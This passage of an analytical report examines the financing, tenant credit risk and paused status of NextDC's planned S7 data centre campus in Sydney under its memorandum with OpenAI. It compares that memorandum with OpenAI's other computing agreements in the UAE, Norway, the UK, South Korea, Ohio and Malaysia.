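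NextDC had A$8.7 billion of cash and undrawn funding in June, and the convertible notes added about A$1.0 billion after the cost of options that limit the dilution of existing shareholders. Subtracting the year's capital spending leaves roughly A$4.7 billion to A$5.2 billion in mid-2027, before any cash from operations. That would not be enough to build S7, and NextDC would also have to finish S4 and M3.

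NextDC therefore planned two further stages for S7. It would borrow against the site alone, then bring in outside investors through a joint venture company, which it calls JVCo. The August slides describe the search for project debt as an "active process" and give JVCo's timing as "2027+".

### Project debt and the joint venture company

With project debt, a company typically puts one site into a separate business that owns nothing else. Banks lend to that business, with the land, the buildings and the lease as collateral. If the project fails, the banks usually have little or no claim on the parent company's other assets.

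Tomaszewski, the finance chief, explained on the August call how this would work at S4. NextDC could remove the site from the group of assets that supports its senior loans. The new debt would then fall outside the senior lenders' two tests, so NextDC could borrow more in total. But the project lenders would depend on the rent from one site.

The owners would contribute their share of the money through the joint venture company. If lenders provided two thirds of S7's A$7.6 billion, as in Choi's figures, the owners would have to contribute about A$2.5 billion. With a 20% stake, NextDC would owe about A$0.5 billion of that, and the land it bought for A$353 million might count towards its share. With a 50% stake, it would owe about A$1.3 billion. Choi assumed 20%, but NextDC had not decided on any split.

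Choi also worked out why investors might want to join. A campus that costs A$15 billion and earns 10% of that each year would bring in A$1.5 billion annually. Buyers of finished, fully let data centres accept a lower return, usually 6% to 7%, because somebody else has already taken the construction risk. At 6.5%, they would pay about A$23 billion for those earnings. After subtracting A$10 billion of debt, the owners' equity would be worth about A$13 billion, and a 20% stake about A$2.6 billion.

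Scroggie thought this was reasonable too, apart from the 20%. But there would be no gain without tenants, and even with them it could be much smaller. If construction cost 20% more and rents stayed fixed, the gain would shrink from A$8 billion to A$5 billion. If buyers also wanted a yield of 8% instead of 6.5%, it would fall to A$0.8 billion, because the finished sites would have cost A$18 billion and be worth A$18.8 billion.

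NextDC therefore wanted to let a site before selling part of it. Scroggie said it would first find a customer for the last 115MW at S4, so that investors would be buying a full building with highly rated tenants. NextDC would presumably have to do the same at S7. When it updated investors in November, it mentioned a joint venture only for S4.

### What S7 would have to earn

NextDC's target yield on cost of more than 10% sets a minimum for S7's yearly earnings. At A$7.6 billion:

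A$7.6 billion × 10% = A$760 million a year

That is three times what the whole company earned in FY26. Spread over the 650MW in How's report, it comes to about A$1.2 million per megawatt. NextDC expects to earn more than A$1.0 billion a year from its existing 740MW of contracts once it is billing for all of them, or roughly A$1.35 million per megawatt. The target for S7 therefore looks achievable if the campus is full and the cost estimate is right.

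The cost estimate is the weaker of those two assumptions. S4's cost per megawatt suggests that S7's share of the A$15 billion is nearer A$9 billion. If so, and if S7 delivered 550MW, it would have to earn more than A$1.6 million per megawatt, about a fifth above the average for NextDC's existing contracts, even though build-to-suit customers generally pay less than colocation customers.

A 10% yield would also leave the owners with much less than a 10% profit, because they would still have to pay interest and tax, contribute to head office costs and eventually replace the generators and cooling equipment. If all the funding for S7 carried the same interest rate as the subordinated notes, interest alone would take A$623 million of the A$760 million. Senior project debt should be cheaper, but only if lenders are confident about the rent.

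### Why lenders care who signs the lease

The length of the lease largely determines how much a project can borrow. Suppose lenders provided two thirds of the A$7.6 billion, or A$5.1 billion, at 7% interest, and wanted the loan repaid in equal yearly payments before the lease ended.

| Length of lease | Yearly payment to lenders | S7's earnings divided by payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | A$721m | 1.05 |
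| 15 years | A$556m | 1.37 |
| 20 years | A$478m | 1.59 |

NextDC's first terms usually run from 10 to 15 years. With a 15-year term, S7 could lose a quarter of its earnings and still pay its lenders. With a 10-year term, a fall of just over 5% would leave it without enough to pay them, so the lenders would either lend less or have to rely on the tenant renewing.

A long lease protects lenders only if the tenant survives the full term. If the tenant under a 15-year lease failed after five years, the lenders would still be owed A$3.9 billion, or A$2.7 billion even if they had received all of S7's earnings until then. They would have to recover the money by re-letting the campus, quite possibly while other AI companies were also giving up space. Lenders charge more interest when they worry about this risk, and each extra percentage point on A$5.1 billion costs about A$51 million in the first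 year.

Scroggie told analysts in August that most of NextDC's contracted business was with customers rated AA or better. AA is the credit rating just below the top grade, AAA, and means a very low risk of default. He also said that Nvidia had agreed to backstop NextDC's contracts with neoclouds for a decade or more, meaning it would pay if they did not. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips. Tomaszewski said he believed Nvidia was rated AA, and that its support also helped neoclouds finance their own equipment.

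These backstops are valuable to NextDC, but they concentrate the risk in Nvidia. Nvidia makes its money selling AI chips, so a slump deep enough to bankrupt several neoclouds would cut its income just as its promises fell due. Nvidia could probably absorb the loss of a few tenants in Australia. NextDC's lenders would also have to assess whether it could honour every such promise worldwide at once, which is harder to judge.

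### Could OpenAI pay?

OpenAI could afford the rent at S7 if it had few other commitments. Tenants might have to pay about A$850 million a year for the whole campus, excluding electricity, to leave NextDC with A$760 million after running costs. That rent is about US$590 million at 69 US cents to the Australian dollar, or 3% of the annualised revenue of more than US$20 billion that OpenAI reported for 2025. The chips would cost far more, adding about US$2.5 billion a year if their A$18 billion cost were spread over five years.

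But OpenAI has many other commitments. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that they came to about US$1.4 trillion over eight years. Fifteen years' rent for all of S7 would be around US$9 billion, less than 1% of that. The rent would be very unlikely to bankrupt OpenAI, but NextDC could lose its tenant if OpenAI couldn't pay for its commitments elsewhere, such as in Texas or Ohio.

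OpenAI was also losing money when it signed the memorandum. Microsoft, which owned a little over a quarter of the company, reported that OpenAI's losses had reduced Microsoft's profit by US$3.1 billion in the three months to September 2025, so OpenAI's total loss was several times larger. Investors have been willing to cover such losses, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had agreed to invest US$110 billion. But a lender to S7 has to consider OpenAI's finances in 2040, which are hard to predict from funding rounds.

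OpenAI's losses and commitments suggest that it would fall well short of an AA rating on its own, though a lender would want to see current accounts before deciding. OpenAI would be a much stronger tenant if its revenue grew for a few more years as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, but NextDC would need the loan before anyone knew whether that would happen.

### What a lender might ask for

Neither company has said what security OpenAI would offer for S7. The possibilities below are inferences from how lenders usually protect themselves and from NextDC's other contracts.

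A lender would probably start by asking OpenAI's main American company to guarantee the lease. If only an Australian subsidiary signed, NextDC might have a claim on little more than a Sydney office. Even with the parent's guarantee, the lender would still be relying on OpenAI's credit, so it might also want a financially stronger company to back the lease. Nvidia already does this for NextDC's neocloud customers and has reportedly backed OpenAI's lease in Ohio, so it might do the same in Sydney. To protect the lender fully, this backing would have to cover the outstanding loan, which would be A$3.9 billion after five years in the example above.

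Alternatively, a large cloud company could sign the lease with NextDC and sell the computing to OpenAI. NextDC would then have a tenant with a high credit rating, but OpenAI would probably pay more, because the cloud company would want a margin for taking the risk.

OpenAI could also put up cash or a bank guarantee as security. Two years' rent, about A$1.7 billion, would give NextDC time to look for another tenant. But it would cover less than half of the loan outstanding after five years and tie up money that OpenAI could otherwise spend on chips.

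The lenders could also put in less. If they provided half of the cost of S7 instead of two thirds, S7's earnings would be 1.4 times the yearly payment even on a 10-year lease. The owners would have to find A$3.8 billion, about A$1.3 billion more, and would carry more of the risk that OpenAI failed. Outside investors in the joint venture company would want a higher return for taking that risk.

Building in phases would put less money at risk. By How's figures, the first 100MW would cost about A$1.2 billion, or somewhat more because it would include much of the cost of the substation and grid connection. A phased build would suit OpenAI, which wanted to start small and expand later if it chose, but it would suit NextDC less well if OpenAI could reserve the rest of the site without having to pay for it.

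All of these arrangements cost money, and a tenant with an AA credit rating would need few of them. Scroggie said the right customer for M5, the planned Melbourne campus, was the one with "the best credit quality at the best price". If NextDC applies the same rule to S7, OpenAI would have to offer a strong guarantor or a higher rent to compete with Amazon or Microsoft for the space.

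## Has the memorandum become a contract?

By early December 2026, neither company had announced a contract for OpenAI to take space at S7. NextDC described the site as uncontracted on 20 November, and no known news report links OpenAI to a signed contract at any other NextDC site. In the year after the memorandum, NextDC signed contracts for more than 420MW with other customers. It then paused every project without a customer contract, including S7, because of a dispute over power lines in Melbourne.

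### The contracts NextDC signed

When NextDC wins a large contract, it usually publishes a new total for its contracted utilisation without naming the customer. It has done this four times since June 2025, once just before the memorandum and three times after.

| Date of update | Contracted total | Increase | Forward order book | What is known about the new contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 (starting point) | 245MW | | 134MW | |
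| 1 December 2025 | 316MW | 71MW | 205MW | No customer or site named |
| 22 December 2025 | 412MW | 96MW | 301MW | No customer or site named; probably M3 |
| 20 April 2026 | 667MW | about 250MW | 544MW | A lease at S4; customer not named |
| 21 July 2026 | 740MW | 73MW | 565MW | No customer or site named; billing due to start in early 2027 |

The order book grew by only 21MW between April and July because contracts leave it once customers start paying. NextDC added 73MW of new contracts, but the capacity it was billing for rose by 52MW, from 123MW in March to 175MW in June.

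The 96MW sale in NextDC's *Contracted Utilisation Update* (2025), published on 22 December, 17 days after the memorandum, appears to be for M3 in Melbourne rather than OpenAI's Sydney campus. For accounting purposes, NextDC dates a long lease with a large cloud or AI customer at M3 from December 2025. It also left its forecast of capital spending unchanged on 22 December, which would be odd if it had just sold 96MW at a site where it had built nothing. A few smaller contracts probably explain the slightly higher total of 416.6MW that NextDC's *1H26 Record Results* (2026) gives for the end of the month.

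The April contract is the best documented. NextDC announced about 250MW of new business and raised its spending forecast for the year by A$300 million, partly to buy equipment for S4 with long delivery times. It launched its A$1.5 billion share issue the same day. The shares had last closed before the launch at A$14.12, according to the offer document, NextDC (2026). By August, NextDC was accounting for S4 as a leased property, and an independent valuer had estimated its market value. A binding contract of this size was therefore clearly reflected in the company's spending, funding and accounts within four months, while the memorandum with OpenAI was not reflected in any of them after a year.

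NextDC's *Contracted Utilisation Update* (2026) reported the last 73MW of contracted capacity in July. NextDC expects to start billing for it between January and June 2027, which rules out S7 as the site. The capacity is probably not at S4 either, because the contracted total there was still 250MW in November. The July contracts may be among the neocloud deals that Nvidia is backing, but NextDC did not mention Nvidia in the update or say what kind of customer had signed.

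### What the order book leaves out

NextDC does not count a memorandum as a sale. In its August results, it limited the forward order book to binding commitments and excluded options, reservations, letters of intent, memoranda of understanding and possible future sales. "Every megawatt in that Forward Order Book is a binding customer contract", Scroggie said.

This means OpenAI could have gone beyond the memorandum, for instance by reserving part of S7, without changing any published total. NextDC said in August that its options and reservations were at a record level, but it did not give a figure in megawatts or name any customers.

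NextDC warned in the same release that some contracts already in its order book might finish late or not at all. It had expected to start billing for 197MW in FY27 and another 221MW in FY28, but the delay at M3 disrupted that timetable within two months.

### Could OpenAI be one of the unnamed customers?

If OpenAI had signed a contract with NextDC without announcing it, S4 would be the obvious site. It is close to S7 and further along, and an undisclosed customer took 250MW there four months after the memorandum.

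Several things make this unlikely. Scroggie said most of NextDC's contracted business was rated AA or higher, and OpenAI would probably rate well below that. S4 accounts for only about a third of the contracted total, so its tenants could be rated lower without contradicting him, but he also expected them to be highly rated, which fits Microsoft or Amazon much better than OpenAI. NextDC and OpenAI had also already announced their plans for S7 together, so they had less reason than most to keep a contract at another site quiet.

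OpenAI's contracts also tend to become public. In September 2026 it signed a multi-year agreement with Firmus, another Australian data centre company, for capacity in Malaysia, according to ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026). No similar agreement with NextDC has become public.

OpenAI might still use NextDC's buildings through a cloud company or neocloud that leases the space. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and such a lease would not turn the memorandum into a contract for S7.

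### Power poles in West Footscray

Work on S7 stopped because of an event that began about 700km away at M3, NextDC's site in West Footscray, Melbourne. NextDC has been developing M3, which is in an industrial precinct, since 2021. To deliver everything it has sold there, NextDC needs more electricity than the local network can supply. Jemena, the electricity distributor, was upgrading the 66-kilovolt lines that feed the site when residents objected to the new power poles.

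Jemena suspended parts of the work in September 2026 and later told NextDC that it did not expect to resume before February 2027. According to NextDC, Jemena cited safety concerns, a lack of access to the work sites, and the local council's refusal, as the road authority, to consent until there was more consultation.

Later increases in M3's power supply depend on new transformers at a transmission substation, and NextDC now expects the first of these transformer projects to finish later than planned. The Victorian Government had also not decided whether to approve the last two stages of the campus. NextDC applied in February 2026 but no longer expects an answer before 2027, because the state held an election on 28 November.

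NextDC asked the stock exchange to halt trading in its shares on 19 October, as it announced in *trading halt of ordinary shares on the Australian Securities Exchange* (2026). Two days later it cut the forecasts it had published less than eight weeks earlier.

| Forecast for FY27 | 27 August | 21 October | 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | A$615m to A$640m | A$475m to A$500m | A$485m to A$500m |
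| Underlying EBITDA | A$385m to A$410m | A$245m to A$265m | A$260m to A$275m |
| Capital spending | A$5,250m to A$5,750m | A$4,500m to A$5,000m | A$4,500m to A$5,000m |

The cut in capital spending was larger than it looks, because the later figures include about A$230 million of interest that NextDC had left out in August. On a like-for-like basis, according to NextDC, the reduction was about A$980 million, or 17% to 19%.

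The new revenue and earnings forecasts exclude even the income from M3 capacity the customer was already paying for, because NextDC could not yet reliably estimate what the affected contracts would contribute. One reason may be that the customer could be entitled to "service level credits", which reduce the bill when a supplier does not deliver what it promised. The capacity remains under contract, "subject to the customer's rights", as Scroggie put it, but NextDC did not say what those rights are. Contracts like this sometimes let the customer leave if the delay is long enough.

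If NextDC promised OpenAI a delivery date for S7 and the grid connection was late, NextDC could owe OpenAI credits while still paying interest on the building. After M3, NextDC has good reason not to sign a contract with a fixed date until it knows when the power will arrive.

### Why the shares fell so far

Ganglani reported that NextDC's shares fell 41.7% on 21 October. The midpoint of the company's earnings forecast had dropped by 36%, but only for one year, and a share price should reflect decades of earnings. The company lost billions of dollars of market value because it expected to receive A$140 million of earnings later than planned.

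Part of the explanation is probably that investors stopped trusting the rest of the timetable. Three quarters of the capacity NextDC had sold was not yet earning anything, and M3 showed that residents and a council could delay even a signed contract at a partly finished campus. A similar delay at S4 would have a much greater effect on earnings.

The market for AI infrastructure was already weak. Firmus had cancelled its Australian share listing on 9 October, with investors reportedly worried about its debt and lack of a building record. AirTrunk postponed a listing in Singapore a few days later, according to media reports that Ganglani cites. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, an American neocloud, had fallen below 80 cents on the dollar, a level that usually means investors see a real risk of default. It is impossible to say how much of NextDC's fall came from M3 rather than from this wider loss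 of confidence.

A week later, on 28 October, NextDC tried to reassure its lenders and investors. It said it had passed its June loan tests without counting the delayed M3 income and expected to pass again on 31 December. Its cash and undrawn funding had barely changed since June, so it was not running out of money when it paused new projects. But it acknowledged that the amount it could draw from its loans would depend on when customers started paying, and a long delay at M3 would leave less room to borrow for anything else.

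### Goodman and Digital Realty buy a stake

The lower share price attracted two competitors. On the evening of 4 November, a company owned equally by Goodman and Digital Realty offered to buy NextDC shares from large investors at A$9.50 each, up to 9.9% of the company. This is known as a share raid, because the buyer can acquire a large holding before the target can respond. NextDC's *Response to Share Raid by Goodman Group and Digital Realty* (2026) called the move "opportunistic" and noted that it came two weeks after the news about M3. NextDC also appointed two investment banks, an independent financial adviser and a law firm.

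The buyers reached their limit on 6 November. According to NextDC, they had bought 75.2 million shares over four days and paid an average of A$9.22 a share, with a maximum of A$10.40. The total cost was therefore about A$693 million. *NextDC pauses uncontracted projects after Australian data centre woes* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, valued the stake at A$715 million, or about A$9.50 a share.

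Goodman and Digital Realty said they did not currently intend to make a takeover offer but reserved the right to make one if circumstances changed. They said they looked forward to "a potential collaboration" with NextDC's board and management. NextDC replied on 9 November that it had received no proposal from them. Neither buyer explained why they stopped at 9.9%. One possible reason is that Digital Realty is American, and foreign investors often need the government's approval to buy 10% or more of a company that owns critical infrastructure.

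The stake does not give its owners control over S7, but it could matter later. Goodman's proposed campus in Eastern Creek would compete with S7 for tenants and grid capacity. If Goodman and Digital Realty took over NextDC, they might build only one of the two campuses. S7 might also be one of their main reasons for a takeover, since NextDC already owns the land. A takeover could also affect the memorandum if the document contains a change-of-ownership clause.

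### NextDC confirms that S7 is on hold

On 21 October, Scroggie said NextDC had paused projects without customer contracts, and the company stopped buying land. Reuters reported on 9 November that NextDC would stop work on all projects without contracts. This was probably the same decision in firmer words, and NextDC did not mention any projects in its release about the stake that day.

Until 20 November, outsiders could only infer that S7 was affected, because it had no contract. NextDC confirmed this when it released the results of a spending review that day. The release lists S7 among the "uncontracted development projects" that "remain on hold", along with S5 in Sydney, M4 and M5 in Melbourne, AK1 in Auckland and another site, GC1. The word "remain" suggests that S7 had been on hold since October.

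The pause covers more than half of NextDC's planned capacity, so the company did not single out the OpenAI project. Pausing S7 probably saved little money in the current year, because NextDC's August plans for FY27 included early works at M4 and a start on S5, but only continued planning for S7. The pause will have more effect in later years, because NextDC can no longer start building as soon as it has approval, which Scroggie had said it would do.

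The review also set conditions for restarting a project. NextDC will commit new money only if a project has:

- customer contracts
- expected returns above the cost of the money invested
- sufficiently advanced power and planning
- funding in place

S7 had no customer contract, announced grid connection or secured funding, and was still early in the planning process. We don't know whether it could earn an adequate return, because that depends on a rent that nobody has agreed on yet.

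These conditions leave less room for OpenAI's original idea to start small with an option to expand. NextDC might accept a contract for a first phase, but it is now unlikely to pay for later phases in the hope that OpenAI will want them. NextDC also has the last 115MW at S4 to sell first, and a tenant who wanted to be in western Sydney soon would probably do better at S4 than at S7.

### The annual meeting

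NextDC held its annual meeting on 20 November, the day it published the review. Scroggie told shareholders that public expectations had changed as AI increased demand for large data centres, and that the concerns of residents around M3 "deserved to be heard earlier", according to EconoTimes' *NEXTDC Shifts Data-Center Plans After Melbourne Community Backlash* (2026). The company promised to set up a permanent community committee for M3 and look at other routes for the power lines, including underground ones. It also does not intend to pursue new developments near homes.

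The new policy on homes should not rule out S7, where most of the neighbours are warehouses. But M3 is in an industrial area too, and objections to power poles outside the site stopped Jemena. S7 would also need new high-voltage lines, which could meet opposition along their route.

NextDC no longer wants to develop some of its land near homes and may sell it. It has not decided on any sale and does not expect to sell other sites in the near term. That suggests it intends to keep S7 for now, though in October the board said it would consider selling sites that were not needed soon.

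At the meeting, 72.03% of the votes went against the executive pay report, EconoTimes reported. The vote against had been 72% a year earlier, according to the *NXT FY25 AGM Report* (2025) from the Australian Shareholders' Association, which represents small investors. Under Australian law, if at least a quarter of the votes go against the pay report two years in a row, shareholders must also vote on whether to make most of the directors stand for re-election. NextDC's shareholders voted against doing so, and the board stayed in place.

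The 2025 protest was about the possible size of a share-based bonus for Scroggie, and it came before both the memorandum and the trouble at M3, so the vote should not be read as a verdict on the OpenAI project. The share price is a better guide to investors' view of the company's prospects. On the morning of the meeting, the shares fell as low as A$9.45, even though NextDC had just raised its earnings forecast slightly. That low was about 30% below their price just before the companies announced the memorandum.

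### Where this leaves the memorandum

Neither company has announced that the memorandum has ended. NextDC explained the pause in October and November without discussing OpenAI, and OpenAI is not known to have commented on it. The two may still be negotiating, or the memorandum may have expired without an announcement. It is most likely dormant, because neither company has much reason to hurry. OpenAI would be committing to a site with no approval or power, and NextDC has plenty of work to finish for customers who have already signed.

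OpenAI and NextDC could still sign a contract despite the pause. When a building does not exist yet, developers and tenants often use a conditional contract, known in Australia as an agreement for lease. OpenAI could promise to take a set number of megawatts at a set price, provided that NextDC obtained planning approval and a grid connection by an agreed date. If NextDC missed the date, OpenAI could withdraw. NextDC could show the agreement to lenders, and OpenAI would not have to pay for a campus that never opened.

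Such a contract would benefit NextDC less than an ordinary one. NextDC would have to spend money on planning and the grid connection while OpenAI could still leave if either came late, and lenders would probably not release much money until both were settled. The contract would still be a large step beyond the memorandum, because OpenAI would have agreed on a quantity and a price for the first time.

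NextDC plans to update investors on M3 with its half-year results in February 2027, or sooner if there is major news. It has not set a date for a decision on S7.

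## How have OpenAI's other computing agreements turned out?

Before OpenAI signed the memorandum for S7, it had announced computing projects in at least five other countries. The status of four is known, and of those only the one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is under construction with OpenAI still publicly a direct partner. None was known to be running OpenAI's models by early December 2026. But OpenAI does make firm commitments, and in August and September it signed agreements for capacity in Ohio and Malaysia.

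### The national projects

| Country | Announced | Basis | Size announced | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | May 2025 | Company partnership under a US-UAE government framework | 1,000MW, with the first 200MW due in 2026 | Building |
| Norway | July 2025 | Stated interest in becoming a customer | 230MW, perhaps 290MW more | Going ahead with Microsoft as the tenant |
| United Kingdom | September 2025 | Stated plan to "explore" buying capacity, after a memorandum with the government | 8,000 chips (about 17MW), perhaps 31,000 | Paused |
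| South Korea | October 2025 | Preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK | Two data centres, size unsettled | In talks |
| Argentina | October 2025 | Letter of intent with Sur Energy | Up to 500MW | Unverified |
| India | February 2026 | Partnership with the Tata group | 100MW, perhaps 1,000MW | Unverified |

Only one of the four projects, the one in the UAE, is under construction, which is a poor record. The result looks much better in megawatts, because the UAE project accounts for about 80% of the initial capacity announced in the first three countries.

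Four cases are too few to estimate S7's chance of success reliably. The countries differ in their energy prices, politics and local partners, and most of the terms are secret. Large data centres also run into trouble whoever the tenant is. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) cites an estimate that at least 47 big projects in the United States stalled, collapsed or failed to win approval in 2026.

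### Norway, the closest match

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* said the company hoped to be an "initial offtaker with the option to scale over time". OpenAI used almost the same words about S7 a few months later. Nscale, a British neocloud, would design and build the data centre at Narvik, in the Arctic, and expected to share ownership equally with the Norwegian industrial group Aker. The two companies aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

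OpenAI and Nscale never agreed on terms for Stargate Norway. Quartz (2026) reported that, according to a source who spoke to CNBC, OpenAI had wanted roughly half of the site's 230MW. In April 2026 Microsoft, which had already committed US$6.2 billion to the site, agreed to rent another 30,000 chips there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reported that those rentals start in 2027.

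OpenAI told CNBC that it was still "moving ahead" in Norway and would get its computing there through Microsoft. It had already promised to spend US$250 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and Quartz reported that OpenAI saw going through Microsoft as a better use of that money than a separate contract with Nscale.

The same reasoning could apply in Sydney, where Microsoft already offers some of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could serve Australian customers from Microsoft's data centres and count the cost towards what it has promised to spend. Or Microsoft could take space at S7 and supply the computing to OpenAI, as OpenAI expects it to do at Narvik.

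Norway is a fairly encouraging precedent for a landlord, because Nscale lost OpenAI as a direct customer and still filled the space. But Narvik has abundant hydropower and Microsoft was already a customer there, while S7 has no announced grid connection and no other known customer.

### The United Kingdom and South Korea

OpenAI's commitment in Britain was weaker from the start. *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) said only that OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. It gave no figure in megawatts. Nscale, again OpenAI's partner, planned to put 23,040 Nvidia chips in a separate 50MW data centre for Microsoft. At that ratio, 8,000 chips would need about 17MW and 31,000 about 67MW.

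OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026 and said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reported that OpenAI's concerns about regulation were mainly about copyright, but suggested that wider uncertainties might be the real cause of the pause. That seems likely, since British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project. Bloomberg also linked the pause to an effort to limit spending before a stock market listing.

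The British plans may not have been very advanced in any case. The Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard and no sign of construction on land meant for a supercomputer. S7 is a more serious proposal because NextDC has bought the land and applied for planning approval.

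In South Korea, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements on memory chips and data centres with Samsung and SK in October 2025. The agreements projected demand equivalent to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, but *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) described this as a production target rather than a binding order.

The data centres have made little visible progress. ServerNews reported that unnamed sources blamed the difficulty of finding a site with enough power and water, and SK said there had been no progress since the signing. *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"* (안, 2026) quotes the head of OpenAI Korea, who gave a different explanation in September 2026. He said the technology had advanced so quickly that OpenAI no longer needed quite the data centre it had imagined a year earlier. He added that talks were continuing and that he hoped to have good news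 soon.

Both explanations could be true, and both matter for S7. OpenAI signed the Sydney memorandum only two months after the Korean agreements, so its requirements at Eastern Creek may have changed as well. NextDC would want to know whether they have before settling the design of a build-to-suit campus.

### Why the UAE is ahead

The project in Abu Dhabi had government backing from the start. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 1GW data centre within a planned 5GW campus, under a technology agreement between the US and UAE governments. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the work. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology, according to a Reuters report in The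 Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The project therefore has a local builder and a state with strong reasons to finish it. S7 has political support in Australia, but no government has offered to pay for it or buy capacity there.

Stargate UAE, the cluster for OpenAI and its partners, is the 1GW first phase of the campus and will cost about US$30 billion. Some reports confuse it with the whole campus. For example, the news agency AFP wrote in *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (eNCA, 2026) that half of Stargate's 10GW was being built in the UAE.

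War has complicated the plan. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the larger project, and some of them expected the later phases to be spread across the country. Two of Reuters' sources expected the first phase to continue with extra protection against air attack. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

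Power could limit the later phases too. The full campus might use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

The first 200MW may not be ready on time. *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026), a press release, still described it on 17 November as "supposed to be live this year". Earlier that month, OpenAI signed four agreements with Abu Dhabi organisations. One was with the state oil company, which plans to run OpenAI's models on computers inside the UAE. None of the four came with a published price or minimum purchase (刘, 2026, *从韩国三星、SK到阿布扎比，奥尔特曼亚洲行释放什么信号？*), but they give the local data centres named customers, which S7 lacks.

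### What the Ohio lease contains

In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease a campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. The 20-year lease covers 4.25GW, nearly eight times the planned IT load of S7, and could expand by another 3.75GW. SB Energy, the SoftBank company that will own the campus, plans to build at least 10GW of power generation for it with SoftBank, which may be why some headlines called it a 10GW campus.

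Nvidia made a US$105 billion financing commitment for OpenAI's Ohio campus, its largest guarantee so far. OpenAI will pay the rent, but Nvidia will back part of the lease and power commitments (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike*). The guarantee takes effect in stages as the data centres open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays.

In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's chips. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment there to bring in US$150 billion to US$200 billion, so sales from one generation would exceed the whole guarantee. It also argues that it could pass the space to another customer if OpenAI left.

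Scaled down to 550MW, the Ohio guarantee would be about US$13.6 billion. That is more than the roughly US$9 billion that S7 might cost to rent for 15 years, but the Ohio guarantee also covers some of the power commitments and a longer term. Similar support would probably satisfy S7's lenders.

It is uncertain whether Nvidia would offer this help. Mitchell reported that Nvidia would be selective, and expected most of its customers to arrange their own land and power. But Nvidia already backs NextDC's neocloud customers, so its help is not limited to giant American campuses. Nvidia would still want a site with secure power, which S7 cannot yet offer.

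### What the Malaysian contract contains

Firmus, an Australian company in which Nvidia has invested, announced its agreement with OpenAI on 8 September 2026. *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI will be an anchor customer at two sites in Malaysia, with computing capacity dedicated to its use. The companies have not published the agreement's price, its exact length or OpenAI's share of the capacity. But Firmus said the agreement took its total contracted capacity above 900MW, which implies that OpenAI has promised to buy a definite amount.

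Firmus also differs from NextDC in supplying working AI computers, in this case Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, along with the building and power. At S7, OpenAI or a partner would have to spend perhaps A$18 billion on chips on top of the rent. OpenAI avoids that upfront cost by buying from Firmus, though Firmus presumably charges more to recover it.

| | S7 memorandum | Ohio lease | Firmus contract |
|---|---|---|---|
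| Amount OpenAI will take | Undecided at signing | 4.25GW | Agreed but unpublished |
| Length | None published | 20 years | "Multi-year" |
| Chips | No supplier named | Nvidia only | Nvidia, supplied by Firmus |
| Third-party guarantee | None announced | US$105bn from Nvidia | None published |
| Opening | Planned for the second half of 2027, now on hold | 2028 to 2030 | Probably by September 2028 |

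Neither signed agreement has produced any working capacity yet. SB Energy and Firmus have both postponed or shelved stock market listings, which may make it harder for them to raise money for construction. The tenant may also be able to leave the contract if a builder fails. OpenAI's rival Anthropic, for example, may reportedly be able to leave a US$45 billion contract with Nscale if Nscale cannot finance or deliver the data centre on time. Unlike the Sydney memorandum, the Ohio and Malaysian agreements give the builder a customer to show lenders.

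### Does Malaysia replace Sydney?

According to ServerNews, OpenAI said the new Malaysian data centres would help it meet growing demand in the Asia-Pacific and the rest of the world. It has not said that they replace S7, so what follows is inference.

Data centres in Malaysia can handle most of what Australians ask ChatGPT. Malaysia is roughly 6,500km from Sydney, so a signal in optical fibre would take at least 65 milliseconds to get there and back. Real cables take longer routes, but the delay would still be hard to notice in an answer that takes several seconds to write.

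The Malaysian sites will probably also be ready before S7. Firmus has five unfinished sites across the region, apparently including the two for OpenAI, and expects them all to open within 24 months of the announcement. S7 could match that only if New South Wales approved it by mid-2027 and NextDC had a tenant, money and power by then.

Price is harder to judge because Firmus has not published what OpenAI will pay or where the electricity will come from, and a price that includes chips can't be compared with NextDC's rent. OpenAI's explanation for the British pause suggests that it cares about energy costs. In Sydney it would face the cost of new network capacity and, under the state's guidelines, long contracts for renewable power.

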